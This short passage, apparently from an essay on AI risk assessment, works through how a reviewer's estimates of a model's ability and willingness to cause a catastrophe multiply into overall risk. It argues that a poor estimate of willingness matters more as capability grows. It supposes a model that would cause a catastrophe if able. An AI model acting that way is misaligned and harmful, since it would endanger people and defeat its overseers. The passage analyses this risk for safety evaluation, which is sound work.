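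Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, and a 30 percent chance that it would do so if it were able. The overall risk is 0.6 percent. If the next model has a 50 percent chance of being able to, and the reviewer's 30 percent estimate stays the same, the risk rises to 15 percent. That 30 percent is a poor estimate, which hardly matters for the first forecast but matters a great deal for the second.
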